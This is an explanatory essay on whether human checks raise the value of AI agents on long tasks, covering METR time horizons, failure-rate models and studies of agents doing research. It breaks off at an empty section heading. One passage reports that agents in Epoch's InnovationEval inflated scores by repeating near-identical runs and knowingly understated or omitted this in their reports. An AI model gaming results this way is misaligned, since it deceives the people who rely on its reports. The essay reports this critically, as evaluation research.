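# Human judgment as a complement to AI agents on long tasks

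## The argument and the measurements it concerns

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands and edit files. It reads the result of each action and chooses the next, until it stops or uses up its budget. Developers and outside evaluators mostly test agents by giving them instructions, leaving them to work without further human help, and scoring the result. An agent's autonomous score is the share of test tasks it completes this way, and it falls as tasks get longer. People who use agents for long tasks often review the plan, interrupt the agent and correct its work, and they sometimes cancel the task. According to one argument, autonomous scores therefore understate how useful an agent is to a person working with it.

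*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes a programming job that takes a skilled person about eight hours. The job is to speed up a tool that replays past trades by writing custom code for a graphics processor, with a target of a thirtyfold gain and no loss of the tool's functions. Suppose each trade changes the cash available for the next, but an agent assumes in the first hour that the trades are independent and can run side by side. It spends the rest of its run tuning fast code that computes wrong balances, so it fails the automatic check and gets the same mark as an agent that wrote nothing. If a colleague had read the plan and corrected that assumption, the agent would have finished. The argument is about runs like this hypothetical one and how common they are.

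### How test runs become a time horizon

The trading task belongs to a suite assembled by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR summarizes an agent's results on the suite as a time horizon, the task length at which the agent's predicted chance of success, based on a fitted curve, equals a stated level, usually 50%. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

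METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks while being timed, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview, the METR researcher David Rein explains that some people take far longer than others and would dominate an ordinary average. For tasks without a usable human time, METR uses estimates. METR excludes failed human attempts, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that counting them would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%.

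METR then tests the agent, which consists of the model and a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and feeds each result back to it. The agent works in the task environment up to a limit on time and on text processed, and nobody answers its questions or comments on its progress. It gets several independent runs at every task, six in METR's current description and eight in the original paper, and each run counts as a pass or a fail. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets a cut-off that represents human performance. Reviewers also check suspicious runs for reward hacking, meaning passes that the agent got by gaming the scoring.

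The last step is the curve. METR (2026) models success as a logistic function of the logarithm of human time, which comes to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, h the agent's 50% horizon, and β a number for how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. METR fits h and β to each agent's passes and failures. When t equals h the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon lies at h divided by 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so take an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon a fifth as long. Its β is about 0.86, and the curve gives it an 80% chance at 24 minutes, 50% at two hours and 23% at eight hours. The smooth curve is an idealisation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and found that difficulty for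 AI systems hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, though it rises almost as the formula assumes elsewhere.

An agent with a 50% chance of success at two hours can have a much higher or lower chance on a particular two-hour task. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A person may only need to run the agent again on tasks with mixed results. If the agent fails a task every time, another identical run is unlikely to help, but a correction from outside might.

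The tasks are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. The human times come from people with little prior context, who are closer to a new hire or a freelancer than to someone who knows the project. When Kwa and colleagues tried a small set of METR's own code changes, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times. A task rated at eight hours may therefore take about an hour for the person who would supervise the agent.

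The specification also matters for the argument because it means an autonomous score includes a good deal of human direction, all given before the run begins. Somebody at METR has already chosen the problem, stated the goal and written the test for success. In ordinary work, the user has to spend time providing that direction.

### The premises

Assisted value is what a person gains in time, success or quality by working with an agent, after accounting for the time they put in. An intervention is any human input to a run after the first instructions.

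1. Agents that fail at long tasks fail largely for want of direction (choosing the problem, the approach and the plan), error recovery (noticing that work has gone wrong and getting it back on course) or stopping judgment (deciding that work is finished, should be abandoned or needs a decision before it goes further).
2. A person working with the agent can supply these.
3. Supplying them costs the person much less time than doing the task.
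4. Therefore an agent's failure alone understates its assisted value.

The sections on direction, error recovery and stopping judgment test the first two premises, with each section covering one human contribution. The third premise depends on how much a few checks can achieve, which the next section covers, and on when human help stops adding value, which a separate section covers. Trials test the conclusion by comparing people and agents working together with either working alone. The section on reading time-horizon figures applies the conclusion.

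METR's tests provide some old evidence for the first premise. Kwa and colleagues read 63 failed runs and sorted them by cause. Of these runs, 31 were by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 were by OpenAI's later model o1.

| Cause of failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
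| Other | 1 | 1 |

Poor planning corresponds roughly to direction, repeated failed actions to error recovery, and giving up too early to stopping judgment. These three failure types make up 24 of the 31 failures for GPT-4 and 24 of the 32 for o1. The total barely changed between the two models, but the mix of failures changed a great deal, so a count from models this old is a poor guide to where agents go wrong now. No one tested whether a hint would have saved a failed run. An agent may give up early because it cannot do the next step, in which case encouragement from a person would help little.

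More recent figures come from working use. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one intervention. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that by November, agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. These figures fit the argument, since people and agents do finish long tasks together, but they do not settle it. A count of interventions does not distinguish saving a failing run from adding a request, or show how many minutes each intervention took.

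Whether the third premise holds depends on those minutes. Suppose a person needs T hours to do a task alone, spends c hours instructing, watching and correcting an agent, and has to start from scratch if the joint attempt fails. If the joint attempt succeeds with probability q, the expected total is c + (1 − q)T hours, which is less than T only if c is less than qT. For the eight-hour trading task and an even chance of joint success, the person breaks even at four hours of supervision. A single two-minute correction is far below that limit, but reading thousands of lines of unfamiliar code to find out that a correction is needed may not be.

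Uplift and complementarity are easy to confuse. Uplift measures assisted value against a comparison condition, such as the same people with no AI or with an older model. Complementarity is stricter, requiring person and agent together to do better than either does alone. If people alone solve 50% of a set of problems, an agent solves 80%, and people using the agent solve 70%, the uplift is 20 percentage points. There is no complementarity, because the people would have done better to accept the agent's answers unchanged. The two measures almost coincide on tasks where the agent alone nearly always fails, since the person alone then does better than the agent, but they diverge as agents improve.

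### Advocates and critics

The main argument for testing people and agents together comes from Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, a position paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They object to what they call the Replacement Paradigm, the habit of treating a problem as solved once a system working alone beats a human baseline. They worry mostly that, because researchers improve what benchmarks measure, benchmarks that test AI alone favour systems that replace workers, and few developers get credit for an AI that asks a good question, admits uncertainty or helps its user learn.

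Kulveit and colleagues also make the narrower claim about understated value. They point out that tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with designing a bioweapon, already assess a person and an AI as a team, and that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk. They make a similar point about the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use the company's Claude models. One of its measures is the longest task that users complete successfully in real sessions. Those users pick tasks that suit the AI, correct its output, solve parts themselves and steer it over many turns, so the figure measures what the person and the AI achieve together.

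The proposed first experiment would take real issues from open-source software projects and assign participants to one of four conditions: a human alone, an AI alone, a human and an AI working together in real time, and a human and an AI taking turns. Researchers would record issues resolved, code quality, time taken, how often people rightly accept or override the AI's suggestions, and how well participants do unaided before and after. The design is useful here because it includes the AI-alone condition, which a test of complementarity needs but an uplift study can omit.

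Kulveit and colleagues would keep solo benchmarks for quick screening and save trials with real participants for systems close to deployment. This is also their answer to the most practical objection, cost. They also consider the objection that people vary, so results will be noisy and hard to reproduce. They reply that human-subject research has standard ways of handling this, but concede that skill at working with AI is an important confounder that researchers must first learn to measure. The paper reports no new experiment, and the studies it cites have mixed results. One found that people and AI together assessed medical evidence more accurately than either alone, while another found that adding an AI teammate often reduced coordination, communication and trust.

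Kulveit and colleagues credit several predecessors for the idea. Kamar described hybrid systems in 2016 that split work between algorithms and crowd workers. Bansal and colleagues showed that improving an AI's own accuracy can make the human-AI team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when the AI will err. Dupuis and Janus set out a programme for close collaboration with language models in "Cyborgism" (2023), and Haupt and Brynjolfsson made an economic case in 2025 for evaluating humans and AI together.

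Critics of the time horizon often make the opposite complaint, that autonomous results overstate what agents can do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated METR-style horizons at 80% success from a broader index of benchmark scores and compared them with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal work. His estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The size of that gap depends on the conversion from the index, but its direction agrees with METR's own findings that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. A main author of the time-horizon paper gave a reason in a January 2026 note for METR (2026): developers can train models on anything that a program can grade, so results on such tasks tend to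 overestimate performance in real work.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), partly answers the complaint. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, though models continued to improve on checkable tasks.

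Naam and Kulveit's group can both be right, because they use the same scores to estimate different things. A horizon may overestimate what an agent will finish unattended in a disorderly codebase and underestimate what a person gains by steering it. The two views conflict over the third premise, because messier work needs more direction and repair from the person, which reduces the time saved. The January METR note warns against assuming that better agents will reduce this human work in proportion. An agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take more labour to fix. The horizon doesn't measure the effect on total human labour, since none of the tasks behind it, as of that note, involved a back-and-forth with a person. Measuring that effect would require recording how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing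 code themselves.

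## Why occasional human checks change the odds on long tasks

How much of a person's time supervision takes depends on how failures accumulate over a long run. The simplest assumption is that an agent has the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, counting minutes by the time a human expert would need. Its chance of success on a task of length t is then

P = 2^(−t/H)

where H is its 50% horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds 50% of the time at two hours, 25% at four and 6% at eight.

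Ord (2025) proposed this model for METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* and compared H to the half-life of a radioactive isotope. One rationale is that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole task. An eight-hour task is then no harder per hour than a one-hour task, but the agent has eight times as long to fail.

Ord compared the model's curves with METR's results for six agents and judged, without a formal test, that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, even though the model has one adjustable number instead of two. The model implies an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues measured a quarter to a sixth. The model fits human results less well. People succeeded in about half of METR's attempts at tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a 6% success rate on 12-hour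 tasks, but their actual rate was still above 20%.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis had fitted a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success is 2^(−(t/H)^k), where t is the task's length and H is the horizon. The failure rate falls as a task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for agents and were 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, an agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 20% of eight-hour tasks, compared with 6% under a constant failure rate.

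However, a falling curve across many tasks does not show that the failure rate falls within any one of them. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 45 minutes on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half. Its failure rate is constant within every task, yet its overall success rate is 50% at two hours and 25% at eight, because almost all the eight-hour successes come from the easier half. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mixture of constant rates can produce any METR-style curve whose steepness β is 1 or less.

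Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations, because they show how much tasks differ in difficulty. In METR's public data, Zhao found no statistically significant evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the older data release, the runs suggested that the rate rises within a task, as it would if errors compounded. That result depends on several assumptions that cannot be checked against the data, and in the newer release it disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks with timed human attempts. A constant rate is still a reasonable starting point for calculations.

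### An eight-hour task in eight stages

An agent with a two-hour horizon, left alone on an eight-hour task, gets it right 6% of the time. Two hours is close to METR's figure for GPT-5 in August 2025 and well below the horizons of today's leading agents, but the odds depend only on the ratio of task length to horizon.

Now suppose the person divides the task into eight one-hour stages, checks each result, and has the agent redo any stage that is wrong before it continues. A stage succeeds 71% of the time, so getting all eight right takes about 11 runs on average (8 divided by 0.71). At six minutes a check, the person spends about 68 minutes checking. If the checks are perfect, the finished task is always correct, and the person saves nearly seven of the eight hours.

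If the person checks only at the end, the agent needs 16 full attempts on average. At 30 minutes a check, reviewing them takes eight hours, as long as doing the job by hand. The agent needs so many because all eight stages must succeed in the same attempt, and the chance of that is 0.71 to the eighth power, or about 0.06. With a check after each stage, the agent repeats only the failed stage and keeps the earlier work.

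If a reviewer doing a final check can find the first mistake, they can restart the agent from there instead of discarding the whole attempt. An eight-hour run at this failure rate has 2.8 fatal errors on average, so the person would need just under four reviews, or a little under two hours at 30 minutes each. Finding the first mistake in eight hours of work would probably take longer than 30 minutes, but much of the advantage of staged checks clearly comes from keeping good work.

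*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches with 48 participants, who supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. The researchers planted errors early, in the middle or late in the run. In both conditions, a participant who found the first wrong step could have the agent redo the work from that point. Checks at intervals chosen by a mathematical model cut the average completion time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. They cut it by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each check was also 38% shorter, since participants had only the latest steps to judge. The tasks took about four minutes, and participants spent 78% of the time waiting for the agent, so the result is weak evidence about how much attention a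 day-long task would need.

The best spacing between checks depends on whether longer stages take longer to check. The table applies the constant-rate model to the same eight-hour task.

| Stage length | Chance a stage succeeds | Average number of checks | Person's time at six minutes a check | Person's time if a check takes a tenth of the stage length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 84% | 19 | 114 min | 57 min |
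| 1 hour | 71% | 11.3 | 68 min | 68 min |
| 2 hours | 50% | 8 | 48 min | 96 min |
| 4 hours | 25% | 8 | 48 min | 192 min |
| 8 hours | 6% | 16 | 96 min | 768 min |

If the person only has to run tests and look at the results, stages of two to four hours take the least of their time. If they have to read everything the agent wrote, short stages are better.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derived a similar rule for chains of model calls that minimizes total work, including the model's own. When errors are rare and each check takes a fixed amount of work, the best interval between checks is roughly the square root of the ratio of the work per check to the chance of error per step. When the work per check grows in proportion to the interval, checking every step is best. They tested this on 16-step arithmetic chains with GPT-6 Astra, which made an error on about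 5% of steps. As they raised the work per check from 1 to 4 to 16 model calls, the best interval rose from 4 to 8 to 16 steps, as they had forecast. A program did the checking and made no mistakes, whereas a human checker might.

### Errors that the checker misses

Suppose the person notices a share r of the wrong stages and accepts the others, and that any accepted error ruins the final result. If s is the chance that a stage succeeds, an accepted stage is right with probability

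s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − r))

and the whole task is right with that probability raised to the eighth power. With a catch rate of 80%, an accepted stage is right 92% of the time and the whole task about 53% of the time. At 50% the figures are 83% and 22%. The person would need to catch about 95% of errors to get the whole task right 85% of the time.

A person who misses more errors spends only slightly less time checking, because they order fewer reruns. Checking takes 68 minutes with a perfect catch rate, 63 minutes at 80% and 56 minutes at 50%. A careless supervisor therefore looks slightly more efficient until someone uses the result. If no final test exposes the failure, the person hands over bad work. If a test does expose it and the person then does the job from scratch, the expected total is 4.8 hours at an 80% catch rate and 7.2 hours at 50%, compared with eight hours without the agent.

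These figures assume that the checker never rejects correct work. Zhao and colleagues also give the formula for a checker who sometimes does. If the checker catches 80% of errors but rejects a tenth of the good stages, the task takes about one more stage run and comes out right 49% of the time instead of 53%. Success falls because each time the agent redoes a good stage, it may make an error that the checker misses.

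A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If each check catches 80% of errors, adding the second raises the success rate from 53% to 88%, and the two together take about 134 minutes of the person's time. A second look by the same person is unlikely to be independent, because whatever hid the error the first time is still there. Running a test after reading the code is more likely to catch what the reading missed. The section on error recovery covers catch rates in practice, but in one user study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants reading an agent's log missed small errors with large effects.

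### Reruns that cannot help

The worked example also assumes that every rerun has a fresh 71% chance of success, but GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of METR's tasks near its horizon. Suppose the eight-hour job consists of four two-hour stages, each with a one-in-three chance of being like those tasks. The agent would then have about an 80% chance of reaching a stage it can't complete, however many times it tries. This estimate is rough because METR runs each task only about six times, and an agent with a 30% chance of success would fail all six runs on 12% of such tasks. Stages of one project may also resemble each other more than separate tasks do.

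The pattern extends beyond GPT-5. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, either every run passed or every run failed. If runs were independent, this would be true of about 60% of the sets.

If the agent always fails a stage, the person has to add something it lacks, such as a fact about the project or a different method, or else do the stage by hand. Adding information takes longer than rejecting a result. In the one-hour version of the example, the person rejects 3.3 stage runs on average. If they spend 15 minutes on each rejection finding the cause and writing a correction, their total time rises from 68 minutes to about two hours. That still saves about six of the eight hours, provided the corrections work.

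Staged checks also help more on some tasks than on others. The agent described earlier has a half-life of 45 minutes on half its tasks and eight hours on the other half. On an eight-hour task from the easier half, it needs two full attempts on average. Reviewing them takes an hour, compared with 52 minutes for hourly checks, so the person gains little by checking every hour. On an equally long task from the harder half, the agent would need about 1,600 full attempts without hourly checks, but only 20 one-hour stage runs and two hours of checking with them. A person who doesn't know which kind of task they have can learn something from the first few stages, since the agent gets a stage right 92% of the time on the easier kind and 40% on the harder.

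The Weibull curve narrows the gap as well. With k at 0.6, a one-hour stage succeeds 63% of the time and hourly checks take 76 minutes, close to the original 68. A full attempt now succeeds 20% of the time, so checking only at the end takes about two and a half hours instead of eight. Staged checks still save more time than a final check, but the claim that final checks save no time depends on assuming a constant failure rate. There is also little data on tasks this long. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more.

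### Tasks that do not divide

All these figures are based on the assumption that an hour-long piece of a long task is equivalent to a separate one-hour task. METR's data can't show whether this is true because, as Zhao points out, they never include the same task at two lengths. There is reason to doubt it, because METR wants its tasks to be coherent units that are hard to split into independent pieces. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

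A task may also be long because one part of it is very hard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that the time a task takes a human depends on both the number of subtasks and how hard each one is, and that long tasks on METR's trend may be more like proving a tricky theorem than working through many routine steps. If an agent is stuck on a proof, hourly checks would mostly show that it hasn't found one yet, and the person checking may not be able to solve the problem either. On the curve fitted to METR's human attempts, people succeed at about 22% of 16-hour tasks, though METR considers those participants poorly motivated for long tasks.

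Splitting also takes work that the example leaves out. Somebody has to specify each stage, pass on what the agent learned in the last one and fit the results together. *Agent Economics* (2026) uses the constant-rate model to estimate these costs for a 24-hour task and an agent with a five-hour half-life, counting each handoff as six minutes of a person's pay. Splitting the task into four to eight pieces lowers the agent's cost from 4.3 times a human's to between one and two times. The estimate applies only to tasks that divide cleanly, and according to the post, architectural decisions and novel research often don't. However, the post also notes that a person can often salvage a mostly finished attempt faster than starting again, and the worked example gives no credit for a stage that is nearly right.

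Some errors are also invisible when the agent makes them. In the trading example from the previous section, the agent assumes in the first hour that trades are independent. Its code runs and gets faster every hour, so a person who checks only speed will keep approving it. If they first compare the balances with the old tool's at the fifth check, the agent has to redo five stages instead of one, and the person has already spent 24 minutes over four checks approving work built on a mistake. More frequent speed checks would not have helped. The person needed to question the assumption while it was still part of the plan, or compare balances on a few trades in the first hour.

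## Direction: choosing the problem and the plan

The agent in the trading example failed because of its approach, which a person could have corrected at the start. Direction also includes choosing a question worth answering and knowing the requirements that the instructions leave out. METR's usual tasks come with most of these decisions already made, but in several studies from 2026 agents had to make more of them, with mostly poor results.

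### Why these decisions are hard to train

Much of AI's recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Newsroom America reports that this method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction.

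A research question may take months to show its value, which depends partly on what other people do with the answer. Nobody learns what the rejected questions would have yielded, so even a good result doesn't show that the agent chose well. Feedback on an approach usually comes sooner, but it is ambiguous because a sound idea tested badly fails in the same way as a bad idea. Unstated requirements are difficult because a scoring program checks only what its writer thought to include. A developer who notices a missing requirement can add it to the program, but the next user will have different requirements.

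### Asking agents to design evaluations

People can grade work that a program can't. METR's researchers, for example, graded the evaluations that models designed for the November update by Kinniment and colleagues. Designing an evaluation is close to choosing a research question, because it requires deciding what is worth measuring.

METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, even though newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", according to Newsroom America. A year earlier, models were "clearly below the bar". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the same two ratings and says that no design was good enough for METR to use. Most likely, the newer models' designs narrowly passed on quality but still needed too much rework to adopt. A borderline draft's value to a researcher depends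 on whether turning it into a usable evaluation is faster than writing one from scratch, which the ratings don't show.

In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had tested Opus 5.5 in September on what was probably a similar task, using a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. Judging arguments is relevant to direction because a plan is partly an argument that certain steps will lead to the goal. Arguments also take less work to grade than research plans, since people can rate each one once and reuse the ratings. However, the model is then graded on whether it agrees with the raters, who may be wrong.

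Faisal notes that the update includes few judgment tasks, which makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them. The designs went from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in about a year, so the finding that none was useful may soon be out of date.

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions and let them choose the approach. The questions came from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ too much from the data a model relies on to make predictions from tables.

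For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented graphics processors to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version on the conference's six-point scale. The agent's personas paper got a 2 and its table-prediction paper got a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and got past every technical obstacle except one bug in the scaffold. This surprised the study's collaborators. Nine of the 11 had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents also had reasonable ideas, and both graders said the hypotheses resembled their own early approaches.

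The agents were weakest at deciding which ideas to keep. The personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It tried the first, saw some positive results, and stopped exploring after five hours without trying the others. The table-prediction agent dropped each of its initial hypotheses after a failed experiment, then wrote a paper arguing that a model's internal activity offers no useful signal. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

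Much of the problem was that the agents relied on small datasets, where a negative result is weak evidence. Suppose an idea has a 40% chance of being right, and a test gives a false positive 5% of the time. If a small test detects a real effect only 30% of the time, a negative result lowers the idea's chance from 40% to 33%. If a larger test detects a real effect 90% of the time, a negative result lowers it to 7%. The agents gave up on ideas after small tests as if they had run large ones, and because they tried their most ambitious ideas first, they were left with the weakest.

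They also made poor use of criticism. Each agent could send drafts to a second AI agent that saw only the finished paper and reviewed it for the conference. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, none of these reviews recommended acceptance. One objected that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", and Nguyen later made much the same point. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, without rethinking the data or the method. The reviews listed fatal and minor flaws together, and the agents gave both similar weight. The agents also put too much trust in the most lenient of three outside review tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

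Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could provide the training signal that open-ended research lacks. Their study can't show whether such a reviewer exists yet, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

Some of the failures were missed requirements. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, even though the agents knew about it. The personas paper had no figures in its main text, while the original had 15. A person could ask for figures in one sentence, but might not think to until they saw a draft without any. Users often discover an unstated requirement only when they see it broken, so longer instructions at the start can't fully replace checking the work in progress.

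Newer models also struggle with ordinary professional work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. This may be partly because workplace tasks tend to carry many unstated expectations.

The study by Kirgis and colleagues covers only two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, in a scaffold made by its developer, OpenAI, produced nearly all the same failures. Both models are now behind the leading ones. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the study, leaves open how quickly targeted training and better scaffolds could overcome the agents' lack of creativity and judgment.

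### When the agent already knows the approach

Kirgis and colleagues found capable engineering and poor judgment, which suggests that agents might succeed if someone gave them the right approach. Epoch's InnovationEval test offers some evidence against this. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test, in which Epoch asked agents to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. Post-training refines a model after its initial training on large amounts of text. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

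GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. Compared at similar training times, it achieved 15%, apparently by copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

Both agents inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. If an agent reports the best of ten runs of a useless method, the score will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true mean. The agents' transcripts show that both recognised the effect and went ahead anyway. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves, and anyone directing such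 an agent would have to do the same.

Newer models came out before Epoch finished, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 began to build it but gave up after several negative experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, and Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as is having them.

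Choosing the approach for the agent was therefore not enough in this case. But a person, unlike a paper, can look at a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong. Fable 5.1 abandoned a method that works, apparently because it took early failures too seriously, as the agents in the other study did. Someone who knew the method worked could have told it to look for a mistake in its code, but in new research nobody knows in advance whether a method works. The section on error recovery covers LongCLI-Bench, which gave agents human plans for programming tasks.

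### Where agents succeed without steering

Agents have also done long and difficult work with no human steering, so length alone doesn't explain these failures. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), when progress is easy to verify, agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. Examples include rebuilding a complex program without seeing its source code, finding security vulnerabilities and making code run faster. METR found agents much weaker at challenges that called for strategic judgment.

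Kirgis and colleagues list research results of the same kind. Agents have beaten human experts or human baselines at training a small language model efficiently, at using a weaker model to train a stronger one, and at improving the tools of an automated research system. AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly proposes and tests variations on a program, has improved on earlier results in mathematics and computing. In each case a program could score every attempt.

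People had also made important decisions before these runs began. Prime Intellect, an AI company, tests agents on a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error in as few steps as possible. The agents start from a tuned script that takes 3,290 steps, while the latest claimed record is 2,600. They have to find every improvement themselves, but someone else has chosen the problem and the measure of success. The agents also know that a better method exists, which gives them a reason to continue after a failed experiment.

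When ideas are quick and inexpensive to test, an agent can make up for poor judgment about which to try by trying many. Suppose one idea in 50 works. If an agent can try 100 ideas and a program reliably identifies the ones that work, the agent has an 87% chance of finding at least one. If each idea takes days to test and there is time for only three, the chance is 6%. Now suppose a person can pick ideas well enough that one in five works. The chance of success rises from 6% to 49% with three attempts, but only from 87% to nearly 100% with 100 attempts. On these assumptions, human direction helps most when testing an idea is slow or expensive.

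InnovationEval shows that having a score is not always enough. Each attempt involved training a model, which limited how many ideas an agent could test. The task called for a new technique, but the score did not measure novelty, so an agent could raise its score by copying an old method. It could also do so by repeating runs, because scores varied between them. Both agents did some of this.

### Would a person's direction have rescued the runs?

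These studies show that agents working alone often lack direction, but none of them compared an agent alone with the same agent under human direction, so they don't show that a person could have supplied it. Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times, to fix the scaffold bug, extend the deadline by 24 hours and ask for a more readable rewrite. None of these interventions suggested an approach. The personas agent spent nine hours of the extra day testing a new method, which failed. The graders still found the papers hard to read.

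General advice had little effect either. Agents in pilot runs committed to an approach too early, so the researchers required 48 hours of exploration before an agent could start writing. A second AI agent could waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient, and the personas agent still settled on its method after five hours. More specific advice might have worked better. A person could have told the table-prediction agent to test its best hypothesis on a larger dataset before dropping it, or said which of the reviewers' objections was fatal. The agents already had most of the criticism they needed, so the person would have contributed by deciding what mattered most and insisting on it.

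Such direction could be worth a lot of a researcher's time even if it rarely succeeded. The original authors worked on their questions for months. Suppose one of them spent 500 hours, and directing an agent would give a 10% chance of an equally good answer. By the break-even rule, the author could spend up to 50 hours on the joint attempt. A careful review of an agent's paper took days. If the review took 16 of the 50 hours, 34 would remain for direction. At a 2% chance of success, the limit would be ten hours, less than the review alone. The calculation leaves out the value of partial results, although both agents produced minor findings that interested the graders.

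Nobody has measured that chance of success for these questions. The original authors would be the wrong people to test, because they know which approach worked and their advice would give away part of the answer. A fairer experiment would recruit researchers who know the field but not the result, and give each a fixed amount of time per day to direct an agent. Other agents could receive an automatic prompt to reconsider their plan at the same times, which would separate the value of the advice from the value of the interruption.

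## Error recovery: noticing and repairing wrong turns

LongCLI-Bench, a February 2026 benchmark of long programming tasks, tests the same agents with and without human guidance, a comparison missing from the research studies in the previous section. It mostly tests the repair of errors, though. Evidence about noticing errors comes from studies of people checking agents' work and from one company's code reviews.

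### How long runs go wrong

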